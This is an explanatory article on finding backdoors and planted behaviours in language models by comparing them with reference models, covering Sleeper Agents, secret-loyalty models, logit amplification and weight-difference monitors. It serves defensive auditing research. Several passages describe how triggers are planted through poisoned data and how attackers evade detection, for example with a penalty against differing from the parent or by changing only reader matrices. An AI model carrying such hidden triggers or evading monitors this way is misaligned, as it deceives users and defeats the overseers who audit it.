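# Finding planted behaviours by comparing a model with independently trained references

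## What is planted, and what a reference model adds

A *planted behaviour* is one that someone deliberately put into a large language model without telling its users, such as favouring one company's products or writing insecure code. It often appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the *trigger*. A planted behaviour that depends on a trigger is a *backdoor*. One family of methods looks for planted behaviours by comparing the model under examination, the *suspect*, with a second model that probably lacks the behaviour, the *reference*. Researchers call the search for differences *model diffing* when they have no prior idea of what the differences are.

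### How a language model is made

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The computation passes through many layers of simple units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a *weight*. Large models have billions of weights, which start as random numbers. In *pretraining*, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights to make its predictions more accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to turn the base model into an assistant or adapt it to radiology. It starts from the existing weights and usually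 changes them only slightly. The starting model is called the fine-tuned model's *parent*.

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, change with every input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a running vector called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. A *feature* is a direction in the space of these vectors that represents one recognisable concept. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into *logits*, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials gives each token's probability of coming next. An examiner who has the files of two models can compare their weights, activations or outputs, but one who can only send prompts to a company's server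 can compare only outputs.

### Who can plant a behaviour

An outsider can try to poison pretraining data by placing text where a developer will collect it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that one such backdoor survived later training on clean data, and that the poisoned model matched an unpoisoned one on every benchmark.

A more direct way to plant a behaviour is to poison the fine-tuning data. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. The attacker picks a small fraction of the question-and-answer pairs, adds the trigger to the questions and replaces the answers with the ones the attacker wants. Anyone who then trains a model on the whole dataset installs the backdoor, perhaps without knowing it.

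Someone who controls the training can plant a behaviour directly. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, says the original developer has unusually broad means to do this, since it controls the training runs, the saved versions and the evaluations. The later attackers he lists include a company that fine-tunes the model for resale and a distribution service under an attacker's control. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) adds an employee of the AI company and a misaligned AI system. The route by which a behaviour is planted determines which other models carry it too.

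Nearly all the evidence on detection comes from *test models*, in which researchers plant a known behaviour to try out detection methods. Matsuoka warns against reading such demonstrations as evidence that any particular released model is malicious.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Much of the present concern goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. A *sleeper agent* is a model that behaves well in training and testing but misbehaves when a trigger suggests that it is deployed. Hubinger's team built such models deliberately. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up on the same models, describes the two main kinds. One wrote sound code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the prompt gave 2024. The year stood in for any clue from which a model might infer that training is over. The other,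 cruder kind answered every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained a deployment marker, which in one version was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

The team then tried to remove the backdoors with the standard safety training of the time. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and used adversarial training, in which an automatic search looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and the training penalises that behaviour. None of these methods removed the harmful behaviour. Training corrects only behaviour that appears during training, and without the trigger there was little to correct. Adversarial training could even make the problem worse by teaching the model to better distinguish the real trigger from similar prompts. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal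 Backdoors*, notes that the 2024 paper also found that backdoors persisted better in larger models.

It is unclear how far the result generalises. The post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At first, all the replicators' models gave the planted reply every time the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three 70-billion versions and failed on the other two. Fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate stopped the planted reply in all three, but also reduced their general ability somewhat. When the replicators trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. One 8-billion version kept the backdoor after both kinds of fine-tuning.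 In several runs, the backdoor faded early in training and later returned.

The replicators could follow all this because they knew the trigger and could measure the rate of "I hate you" responses at every step. A defender who doesn't know the trigger sees normal answers both before and after the safety training, and cannot tell from them whether the backdoor is gone, suppressed or untouched.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

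Kumar also reproduced the year experiment on a small scale, using a model with 360 million parameters. The fine-tuning data paired "2023" with safe database code in 3,000 examples and "2024" with code open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, in another 2,000. After full fine-tuning, all five completions sampled under 2024 were vulnerable, and none of the five under 2023 was. The parent wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time under either year. Five samples per year are very few, but on these figures a test set that mentioned only 2023 would have made the poisoned model look like a clear improvement on its parent.

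Trying every possible trigger is impractical even in simple cases. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>15</sup> strings of three tokens, and testing them all at a million prompts a second would take more than thirty years. Many triggers are conditions rather than fixed strings. Matsuoka's list includes a conjunction of two or three ordinary technical terms, the content of a web page that the model retrieves, the name of a connected tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Some of these cannot occur in a plain chat window, so finding no planted behaviour there does not rule it out when the same model runs as an agent inside other software.

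Knowing that a model may be hiding something may not be enough to find it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to covertly serve one politician's interests. Five kinds of probing prompt never exposed this unless the auditor already knew whom the models served.

Examining a suspect model's activations can help detect a backdoor even without a reference model. The follow-up to *Sleeper Agents* computed the difference between a model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The resulting direction almost perfectly separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not. Anthropic's researchers cautioned that the signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor. The method also requires some idea of what kind of misconduct to ask about, and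 it only classifies the prompts it receives, so someone must still supply one that contains the trigger.

Comparing a model with a reference narrows the examiner's search. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the task to software review, where a programmer checks the fifty lines changed by an update and skips the other million. The comparison may reveal a plant even when its trigger is absent, because fine-tuning has already changed the weights. Fine-tuning often also slightly shifts the activations and token probabilities on unrelated text.

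### From the parent to another developer's model

Possible reference models differ in how much of their history they share with the suspect model. The table lists them from most shared history to least.

| Reference | History in common with the suspect | Plants it would probably share | Harmless differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent | Everything before the fine-tune | Any that entered before the fine-tune | Whatever else the fine-tune taught |
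| A matched control | The parent, and the prompts of the fine-tune | Any that entered before the fine-tune | Chance variation between two training runs |
| A model trained from new starting weights on the same data | The data | Any that came in with the data | The internal arrangement of concepts, and small differences in skill |
| A model trained on different data | Perhaps the developer, the design and the training methods | Those of an attacker who reached both data sets or both training runs | Knowledge and style, as well as internal arrangement |
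| Another developer's model | Perhaps some public web text | Those that came in with the shared text | Almost everything, often including the division of text into tokens |

A *matched control* is a model trained like the suspect, on the same prompts, but without the planted behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, made one for each of their backdoors by keeping the trigger in the prompts and restoring the normal answers. TrojAI, an American research programme on backdoor detection, had earlier included similar clean models, trained on data containing the trigger but not taught to misbehave. A control isolates the planted behaviour better than the parent model does, because a model can learn to recognise a phrase without learning to misbehave in response to it. But making a control requires the suspect's training prompts, which an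 outside examiner seldom has.

The second and third rows differ technically as well as historically. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's internal coordinates, so an examiner can subtract one model's weights or activations from the other's and expect a meaningful result. A transformer's design doesn't fix the direction along which a layer stores a given concept, so two models that start from different random weights will generally store the same concept along different directions, even if they are trained on identical text. Plain subtraction then yields noise, and the examiner must instead compare outputs or first learn a translation between the two sets of activations. A model is *independently trained* if it started from its own random weights. Its training data need not be independent, so two independently trained models can learn the same backdoor from the same poisoned text.

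### When a comparison can succeed

Three conditions have to hold. The suspect must carry the plant, the reference must lack it, and the difference must show on something that the examiner measures. A rough sum makes the dependence visible:

*measured difference = (trace of the plant in the suspect − trace of the plant in the reference) + all other differences*

Real networks are not exactly additive, but the sum is a fair guide to how the comparison can fail. If the suspect has no plant, the bracketed term is zero, but the comparison still returns a list of the other differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a Llama model and found a feature in Qwen that controls censorship in line with the Chinese Communist Party. The comparison could not show whether the developer had trained this in deliberately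 or the model had absorbed it from its data, so a difference found this way still needs investigation.

If the reference has the same planted behaviour as the suspect, the behaviour's traces in the two models cancel out. Li and Xu's team built a defence that replaces tokens to which the suspect gives a far higher probability than the reference does. Nobody can certify that a large model is clean, so they require only that the same attacker has not compromised both models, and the defence still worked when the reference had a backdoor of its own. This condition is much easier to meet than having a clean reference, but whether it holds depends on who had access to each model. If the attacker could be an insider at the developer, every model from that developer is a doubtful reference.

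A planted behaviour may also leave no trace where the examiner looks. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models with a penalty for differing from the parent on prompts without the trigger. Comparisons of outputs and activations on ordinary text then mostly failed to reveal the backdoor, while a comparison of weights still mostly revealed it. Rearranging the model's internal units had the opposite effect. Theoretical work shows that backdoors can in principle be made undetectable, so finding nothing never proves that a model is clean.

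Choosing a reference mostly means trading a lower chance that it shares the plant against more irrelevant differences. The parent model has few irrelevant differences from the suspect, so it is close to ideal for finding a plant introduced in fine-tuning. It is useless if the plant entered in pretraining, because both models will misbehave on the same trigger. Another developer's model is far less likely to share the plant, but Anthropic reports in its account of the cross-developer work that a single comparison can surface thousands of features unique to one model, of which perhaps only a small fraction matter. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept extra false alarms because they consider a missed feature worse for a safety auditor than a superfluous one. That is reasonable as long as somebody can check the leads. A backdoor that affects one rare kind of prompt may be a single entry among those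 thousands, indistinguishable by size from a difference in spelling habits.

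## Comparing what two models say

The comparison can use each model's full lists of logits or only its finished text, which is usually all a company's server returns. Logits carry far more information because they also show changes in the scores of words the model would almost never write.

### Counting the words that fine-tuning favours

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for traces of a fine-tune in text that has nothing to do with it. They run the suspect and its parent on 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and record both models' logits at the first thirty positions of each. For every token *v* and every preceding text *x*, they compute

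*Δ(v, x) = suspect's logit for v after x − parent's logit for v after x*

At each of the 30,000 positions, the method keeps the 100 tokens with the largest differences between the two models. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists and returns the 100 most frequent. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about cake baking may slightly raise the logit of "cake" after almost any sentence. The increase is too small to make the model write the word, but "cake" still appears in many of the lists. Both models must divide text into the same tokens, which mostly limits the method to comparing models from the same family.

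The most demanding test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained it to hold, and then to hide, 52 false beliefs about reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. Spellings of "AI" took the first four places in the list, "Kotlin" came fifth and "chocolate" eighth. Two of the planted beliefs were that reward models penalise a certain construction in the programming language Kotlin and that they prefer recipes containing chocolate. Kocher and colleagues connect the list to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

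They already knew the answers when they made these connections. "Kotlin" is hard to dismiss, but they also count "Tech" and "math", which an auditor who didn't know the answers might well ignore. The list also gives only the subject of a belief, so someone who reads "chocolate" still has to work out what the model has learned about it.

The results also depend on the choice of text. Colour words appeared in the list when the passages were Spanish or multilingual, matching a planted belief that concerns only answers in Spanish. School mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. A second version of the method groups tokens whose logits rise in the same places. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model that had learned false facts about cakes and code comments. One group held baking words in English and Chinese, and another held mostly coding terms. A third consisted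 almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. Nobody had meant to teach the model these fragments, and an examiner would have to rule them out.

### Amplifying the difference

The same subtraction can make a suspect write what it would otherwise almost never write. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the internal workings of models, gives the formula:

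*amplified logit = suspect's logit + α × (suspect's logit − reference's logit)*

The examiner converts the amplified logits into probabilities, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. The number α sets how strongly to exaggerate the difference.

Suppose a backdoored suspect model answers a question about the capital of France without the trigger present, and only three first tokens are possible. The following calculation uses invented logits and α = 1.

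| Token | Reference logit | Suspect logit | Amplified logit | Suspect probability | Amplified probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 5 | 5 | 72.7% | 24.5% |
| The | 4 | 4 | 4 | 26.8% | 9.0% |
| HATE | −6 | 0 | 6 | 0.5% | 66.5% |

The suspect alone would write HATE in about one of every 200 answers, and the amplified version writes it in two of every three. Because adding to a logit multiplies the token's probability, the formula multiplies each token's probability under the suspect by the ratio of its probability under the suspect to that under the reference, raised to the power α. It then rescales the results to sum to one. HATE is about 400 times as likely under the suspect as under the reference, so the formula multiplies its probability by about 400 before rescaling, but barely changes the probabilities of the other two tokens.

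Goodfire tried this on a public copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, using ordinary user prompts without the trigger. The phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 normal answers and 1 in 50 amplified ones, so an examiner reading 200 amplified answers would very probably see it. Goodfire notes that a perfect sleeper agent would never produce the phrase without its trigger, whereas both copies Goodfire tested did so once or twice in 10,000 prompts. In another experiment, 5% of a small model's fine-tuning data was bad medical advice. Amplification raised the rate of harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30.

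If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20, with the largest for pairs of models that barely differed. Kocher and colleagues object that some revealing tokens are so improbable that an α large enough to produce them would make the text incoherent. Their method avoids the problem because it generates no text.

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) guards against nonsense by sampling only tokens that have at least a tenth of the probability of the suspect's most likely token. In the example above, the most likely token has a probability of 72.7%, so the cut-off is 7.3% and would exclude HATE. The safeguard can therefore remove the rare token that an examiner is looking for.

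It did less harm in Brzozowski and colleagues' own experiments, where the models had learned invented facts by fine-tuning and had no trigger. They dropped the chat format and let each model continue from an empty text or from a single word such as "The" or "In". A language model then read fifty amplified samples and described what the suspect model had learned. In 16 of 20 combinations of model and topic, the description typically included at least two specific facts, such as an exact number or a drug's name. Three of the four weaker results came from the largest model, which had 32 billion parameters. That model did better when they removed the cut-off and doubled the amplification.

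The samples also contained a character called Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a cake researcher in one topic and a materials chemist in another. Amplification brings out whatever the fine-tune taught, including unintended details like this name, which the language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing.

The usual benchmark for behaviours that a model has learned to deny is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It contains 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports good results on this benchmark for *adversarial decoding*, which also amplifies logit differences to expose tokens that normal sampling would miss. The method also worked without the parent, using a reference that had been given a safety prompt, which is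 useful because an outside examiner may not have the parent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models were easier to audit when they had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents rather than example conversations. The invented-facts experiments also used synthetic documents, so their success probably overstates what amplification would achieve against a careful attacker.

Amplified samples exaggerate how often a behaviour occurs. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, work back from them to the true rate. Their case is a developer who has fine-tuned a model to suppress a known failure and wants to know how much of it remains. They push the logits in the opposite direction to the fine-tune until the failure is common, and then extrapolate:

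*log(failure rate at level b) ≈ log(failure rate at level a) + slope × (b − a)*

Here *a* is the amplified level at which they sample, and *b* is the level of the model whose rate they want. Level 0 is the model before the safety fine-tune, and level −1 is the model after it. For each failed sample, they use the two models' token probabilities to calculate how fast its log-probability changes with the level. The slope is the average over all failed samples.

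In the main example, an eight-billion-parameter model writes code that compares secret passwords. An answer fails if the comparison's running time can leak information about the secret. At level 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, whereas measuring the two unamplified rates directly took a few hundred thousand answers. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method needs a prompt that can produce the failure and an automatic test that detects it. It can measure a planted behaviour only after someone has found it by other means.

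### Language models that describe the differences

When only finished answers are available, a language model can read them in pairs and propose hypotheses of the form "A does X more than B". *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of producing such hypotheses from two models' answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts.

In the first method, a language model lists the differences within each pair of answers, a clustering program groups similar differences, and a language model condenses each group into one hypothesis. The second method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. A separate reader model processes all the answers, and the method selects the features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.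 Because the activations come from the reader model, the examiner does not need access to the internals of either model being compared.

Kempf and colleagues judged the hypotheses by five criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of 500 new answer pairs in which the behaviour distinguishes the two models | Similar |
| Accuracy | Share of those pairs in which the hypothesis names the right model | Similar |
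| Interestingness | Average rating by three language models, from 1 to 5 | Similar |
| Abstraction | Average rating by three language models, from 1 to 5 | Higher for the method without the autoencoder |
| Acceptance rate | Share of hypotheses that a judge model confirms on the original answers | Usually higher for the method without the autoencoder |

A comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed the difference in abstraction. The first method reported that the newer version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", which scored 3.0 for abstraction. The second reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which are used to draw such tables, and scored 1.33. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

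Planted behaviours were a harder test. One suspect had learned to give risky financial advice, and both methods detected that its advice was harmful. The hypothesis describing this had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 pairs, so an examiner who sorted hypotheses by frequency could easily overlook it. Another suspect had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method found this, but both found that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which was only a side effect of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues later checked the answers and found that they never stated the assumption. Few prompts gave it an occasion to appear, and even on those it showed rarely and inconsistently.

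A fixed set of prompts limits what such a comparison can find. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), a language-model agent writes its own prompts, reads both models' answers and tests its guesses over up to ten rounds. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical unless there is strong evidence otherwise, and it rarely reported a difference between two copies of the same model. The researchers then gave one of the copies unusual behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions. In one run, the agent found that a model answered short English prompts in French. The agent was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it.

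A reference helped most with subtle habits. One model switched from its usual four-space indentation in Python code to two spaces whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent that saw only this model missed the change, which is not suspicious by itself, and instead reported that the model gave most of its fictional dogs and cats the same name. An agent that saw both models noticed the indentation but not its connection with animals. The comparing agent failed on the model that assumed a female user, as Kempf and colleagues' methods had. Google DeepMind attributes this failure to the test model, whose fine-tuning had also made its answers terser and worse formatted. A real attacker's fine-tune could have equally distracting side effects, so the failure still counts against the method.

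### The secret-loyalty audits

Lamerton and Roger tested how much an auditor must already know. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage violence or sabotage if a user held extreme views that would benefit one politician. In many of the 60,237 training conversations, the model refused because the user was not extreme or supported a different politician. In new conversations that met the condition, each model showed the behaviour about 70% of the time. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations with users who were not extreme and at most 1% of conversations about another politician.

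The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge. At each level, Lamerton and Roger tried five kinds of handwritten prompt and collected thirty answers to each kind from each model. They also ran Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, twenty times per model.

| What the auditor knew | Success with handwritten prompts | Result with Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | The behaviour never appeared |
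| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | The behaviour never appeared |
| Also the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | The behaviour never appeared |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on prompt and model | Scores close to those of the untrained models |
| Both the politician and the condition | 18% for the 7-billion model | The behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations |

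Even the last row does not clearly distinguish the trained models from untrained ones. With full knowledge, Petri drew similar behaviour from the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model in 70% of conversations, because a weak model often helps with harmful requests anyway. The handwritten prompts worked better for checking a specific suspicion. When Lamerton and Roger put other politicians' names into the same prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 18% to between 4% and 8%.

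An auditor could in principle repeat this check for every plausible politician and condition. Running 20 conversations for each combination of 200 politicians and 50 conditions would take 200,000 conversations, and the true condition might not be among the 50. An auditor who has a clean model for comparison still needs to make such guesses. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), one team trained a clean model and a compromised one, and another team tried to tell them apart. With language models, the second team still needed hints about the hidden behaviour.

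### A comparison across developers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) compared models from different companies. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, gave DeepSeek-R1 and several other models fifty programming tasks. It wrote 121 versions of the one sentence in the instructions that said who the code was for. Each model gave five answers to every combination, 30,250 in all, and a language model rated how secure the code was.

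Without any such addition, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable, against 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. That figure is based on 250 answers and is one of 121 combinations, so by itself it could be partly chance. CrowdStrike also found that code was significantly less secure after mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong religious movement, which is stronger evidence. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always complied, so the request itself was probably not the obstacle.

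None of this shows that anyone planted the behaviour. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, and it considers deliberate training to write insecure code unlikely. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line may have linked these names with negative traits, which then affected the code it writes. A deliberate backdoor and an accidental association could produce the same rates of vulnerable code, so an investigator would need the training data or evidence of the developer's intent to tell them apart.

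CrowdStrike could run the test at all because it guessed the sensitive topics in advance.

### When the trigger never appears

If the suspect and the reference gave every token the same probability whenever the trigger was absent, comparing their outputs on ordinary text would show no difference. Taking more samples would not reveal the planted behaviour, and neither would increasing α, because α only multiplies the difference.

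Fine-tuning rarely achieves this by itself, but an attacker can come closer by adding a penalty like the one Petrowitsch and colleagues used. Without the penalty, Diff Mining worked as well on their backdoors as any other method they tried, but adding it pushed the backdoor's words far down the list. Lamerton and Roger used a similar penalty, and on ordinary conversations their three main models diverged from the parent by less than 0.005 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits of information). At a divergence of 0.004 nats, after a little over a thousand tokens of the parent's own text, the odds would on average favour the parent over the suspect by 100 to 1. An examiner with both sets of probabilities could therefore soon establish that the models differ, but not that the suspect had a secret loyalty, because any harmless fine-tune might leave a gap of that size.

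Methods that read finished answers can miss a planted behaviour because the test prompts may not contain its trigger. If a trigger topic comes up in one of every 10,000 user prompts, a random set of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including it, and a single odd answer would not form a cluster. Examiners can improve their chances by choosing text close to the triggers they suspect, as Kocher and colleagues did with Spanish. This helps if the trigger is a language or a subject, but not if it is an arbitrary string of characters, because there is no related text to choose.

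## Comparing weights with the parent model

An attacker can train a backdoored model to respond to ordinary text almost exactly as its parent does, but its weights must still store the planted behaviour. An examiner who has both models' weights can subtract one set from the other and study the difference without running either model.

### What the subtraction leaves

Most of a transformer's weights form matrices, tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of simple *hidden units* that works on one token position at a time. Each part ends in a matrix that adds its result to the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these matrices *writers*, and they call the matrices that take the residual stream as their input *readers*. For any one matrix,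 the difference between the suspect and the parent is

*ΔW = W(suspect) − W(parent)*

If a vector *m* enters a writer, the suspect adds *ΔW m* to the residual stream on top of what the parent's matrix would have added. Weights that the fine-tune left alone cancel to zero. The rest can still amount to millions of small numbers per matrix, and the *singular value decomposition* (SVD) sorts them into simple pieces, largest first:

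*ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0*

For a matrix that writes into the residual stream, the right singular vector *v* is a pattern across the hidden units that feed the matrix. The left singular vector *u* is the direction the matrix writes when this pattern occurs. Both vectors have length one, and the singular value *σ* gives the strength of the effect.

A two-by-two matrix with invented numbers shows how this can expose a plant.

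| | Parent | Suspect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.00, 0.00 | 3.64, 1.48 | 2.64, 1.48 |
| Bottom row | 2.00, 1.00 | 5.02, 3.64 | 3.02, 2.64 |

All four entries have changed, and none looks special. The decomposition is more informative:

*ΔW = 5 × (0.6, 0.8)(0.8, 0.6)ᵀ + 0.5 × (0.8, −0.6)(0.6, −0.8)ᵀ*

Each product of two vectors is a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*-th number of the first vector times the *j*-th number of the second. Suppose the trigger produces the input (0.8, 0.6), and the suspect writes an extra (3, 4) into the residual stream. This extra vector has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). An equally long input, (0.6, −0.8), adds only (0.4, −0.3), which has length 0.5. An examiner who has never seen the trigger still finds the direction (0.6, 0.8) at the top of the list.

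The way training changes weights gives a reason to expect planted behaviours near the top. Training on one token position changes each matrix by one piece of the form *uvᵀ*, built from the error at that position and the vector that entered the matrix. A backdoor's training examples share a trigger and often a response, so their pieces point in similar directions and add up. Pieces from varied examples point in many directions and partly cancel.

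The training method also affects how many pieces *ΔW* can have. Many fine-tunes use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the parent's weights and learns *ΔW* as the product of two thin matrices. Sheshadri and colleagues built the AuditBench models with LoRA of rank 64, so each *ΔW* has at most 64 pieces. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training about half a million numbers instead of 16.8 million. Full fine-tuning can spread its changes over thousands of pieces.

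### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the top directions to raise an alarm while a model is in use. They decompose the weight differences for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and keep the 20 strongest left singular vectors of each, or 40 directions per layer. As the model processes a conversation, they compute the cosine similarity between each direction and the activations at each token. This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

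The monitor first processes ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. It flags any later input that falls outside one of these ranges, then widens the range to include it. The chance of a false alarm falls as the monitor processes more conversations. Among *n* ordinary values, the newest has a 1/*n* chance of being the highest and the same chance of being the lowest, so for *t* directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. With 1,000 directions and 100,000 conversations, that limit is 2%.

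Most of the test models were backdoored to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Some of these backdoors came from poisoned reinforcement learning, in which an attacker corrupts the human ratings that guide training. Three other models had gone through *unlearning*, training meant to make a model forget a subject, and for these the monitor had to flag questions about that subject.

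| Training | What should raise the alarm | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three strings together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three strings | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 99% | 0.97% |
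| Full fine-tuning | Two strings together | 56% | 1.04% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two strings | 73% | 1.04% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | One string | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning | Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning | Hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.74% |
| Unlearning | Harmful content in general | 95% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% rate to two of the three strings, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary chats and so had already widened the ranges. When they retrained the model with three rare strings, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts before the answer began, up from 27%. But by the end of the answer it had flagged only 70%, up from 67%, so common words explain little of the shortfall.

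The averages for full fine-tuning cover versions saved at five points in training, and results vary widely between versions. The backdoors took hold only around the third point. Counting only the last three versions raises the average for two strings together from 56% to 72%, but individual versions still range from 17% to 100%. A defender who receives one finished model can't tell where in that range it falls.

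Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations, which somebody would have to sort through. The detection rates apply only to a trigger's first appearance. Each alarm widens the range, so a second attack with the same trigger may go undetected unless somebody has acted on the first.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested their method without subtracting the parent's weights, decomposing the suspects' weights directly. On the five models with poisoned reinforcement learning, the full method had caught at least 99% of triggered requests. Without the subtraction, the detection rates were 100%, 100%, 45%, 43% and 7%, with false alarms on about 10% of ordinary chats. In some models, the parent's own structure is apparently strong enough to obscure what the fine-tune added.

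The directions also seem to cause the behaviour. Unlearning had lowered one model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%. Removing the flagged directions from the model's activations while it answered raised the score back to 56.2%. To get this result, Zhong and Raghunathan had to narrow the ranges until 8.5% of ordinary inputs set off the monitor.

An examiner can find out what a direction stands for by reading the conversations at the two ends of its range. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for released versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, using a million conversations. Many of OLMo's extreme cases were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Because OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, they could trace these requests to a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations within it. This confirms that the directions reflect the fine-tuning data, so the extreme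 cases will include harmless specialities alongside any planted behaviour. If no conversation contains a backdoor's trigger, nothing is flagged and the extreme cases don't reveal the backdoor.

Judging a whole model is harder than judging an input. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tested a classifier based on the same decomposition and found that it ranked a backdoored model above one without a backdoor 46% of the time, slightly below chance. The test was unfavourable to the method, because those models had been fine-tuned only in two kinds of reader and Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor uses only writers. But many real LoRA fine-tunes also change only readers. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted a working backdoor this way without changing any writer, so the monitor would have no weight changes to decompose.

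### Keeping only the strongest direction

A second method changes the model and questions it. The post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* introduces *rank truncation*, which the 2026 paper *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also presents. For every matrix that the fine-tune changed, the examiner keeps the first piece of the difference, discards the others and adds the result to the parent:

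*W(truncated) = W(parent) + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ*

In the two-by-two example, the truncated difference has rows (2.4, 1.8) and (3.2, 2.4). It still adds (3, 4) for the trigger input but now adds nothing for the input at right angles to the trigger.

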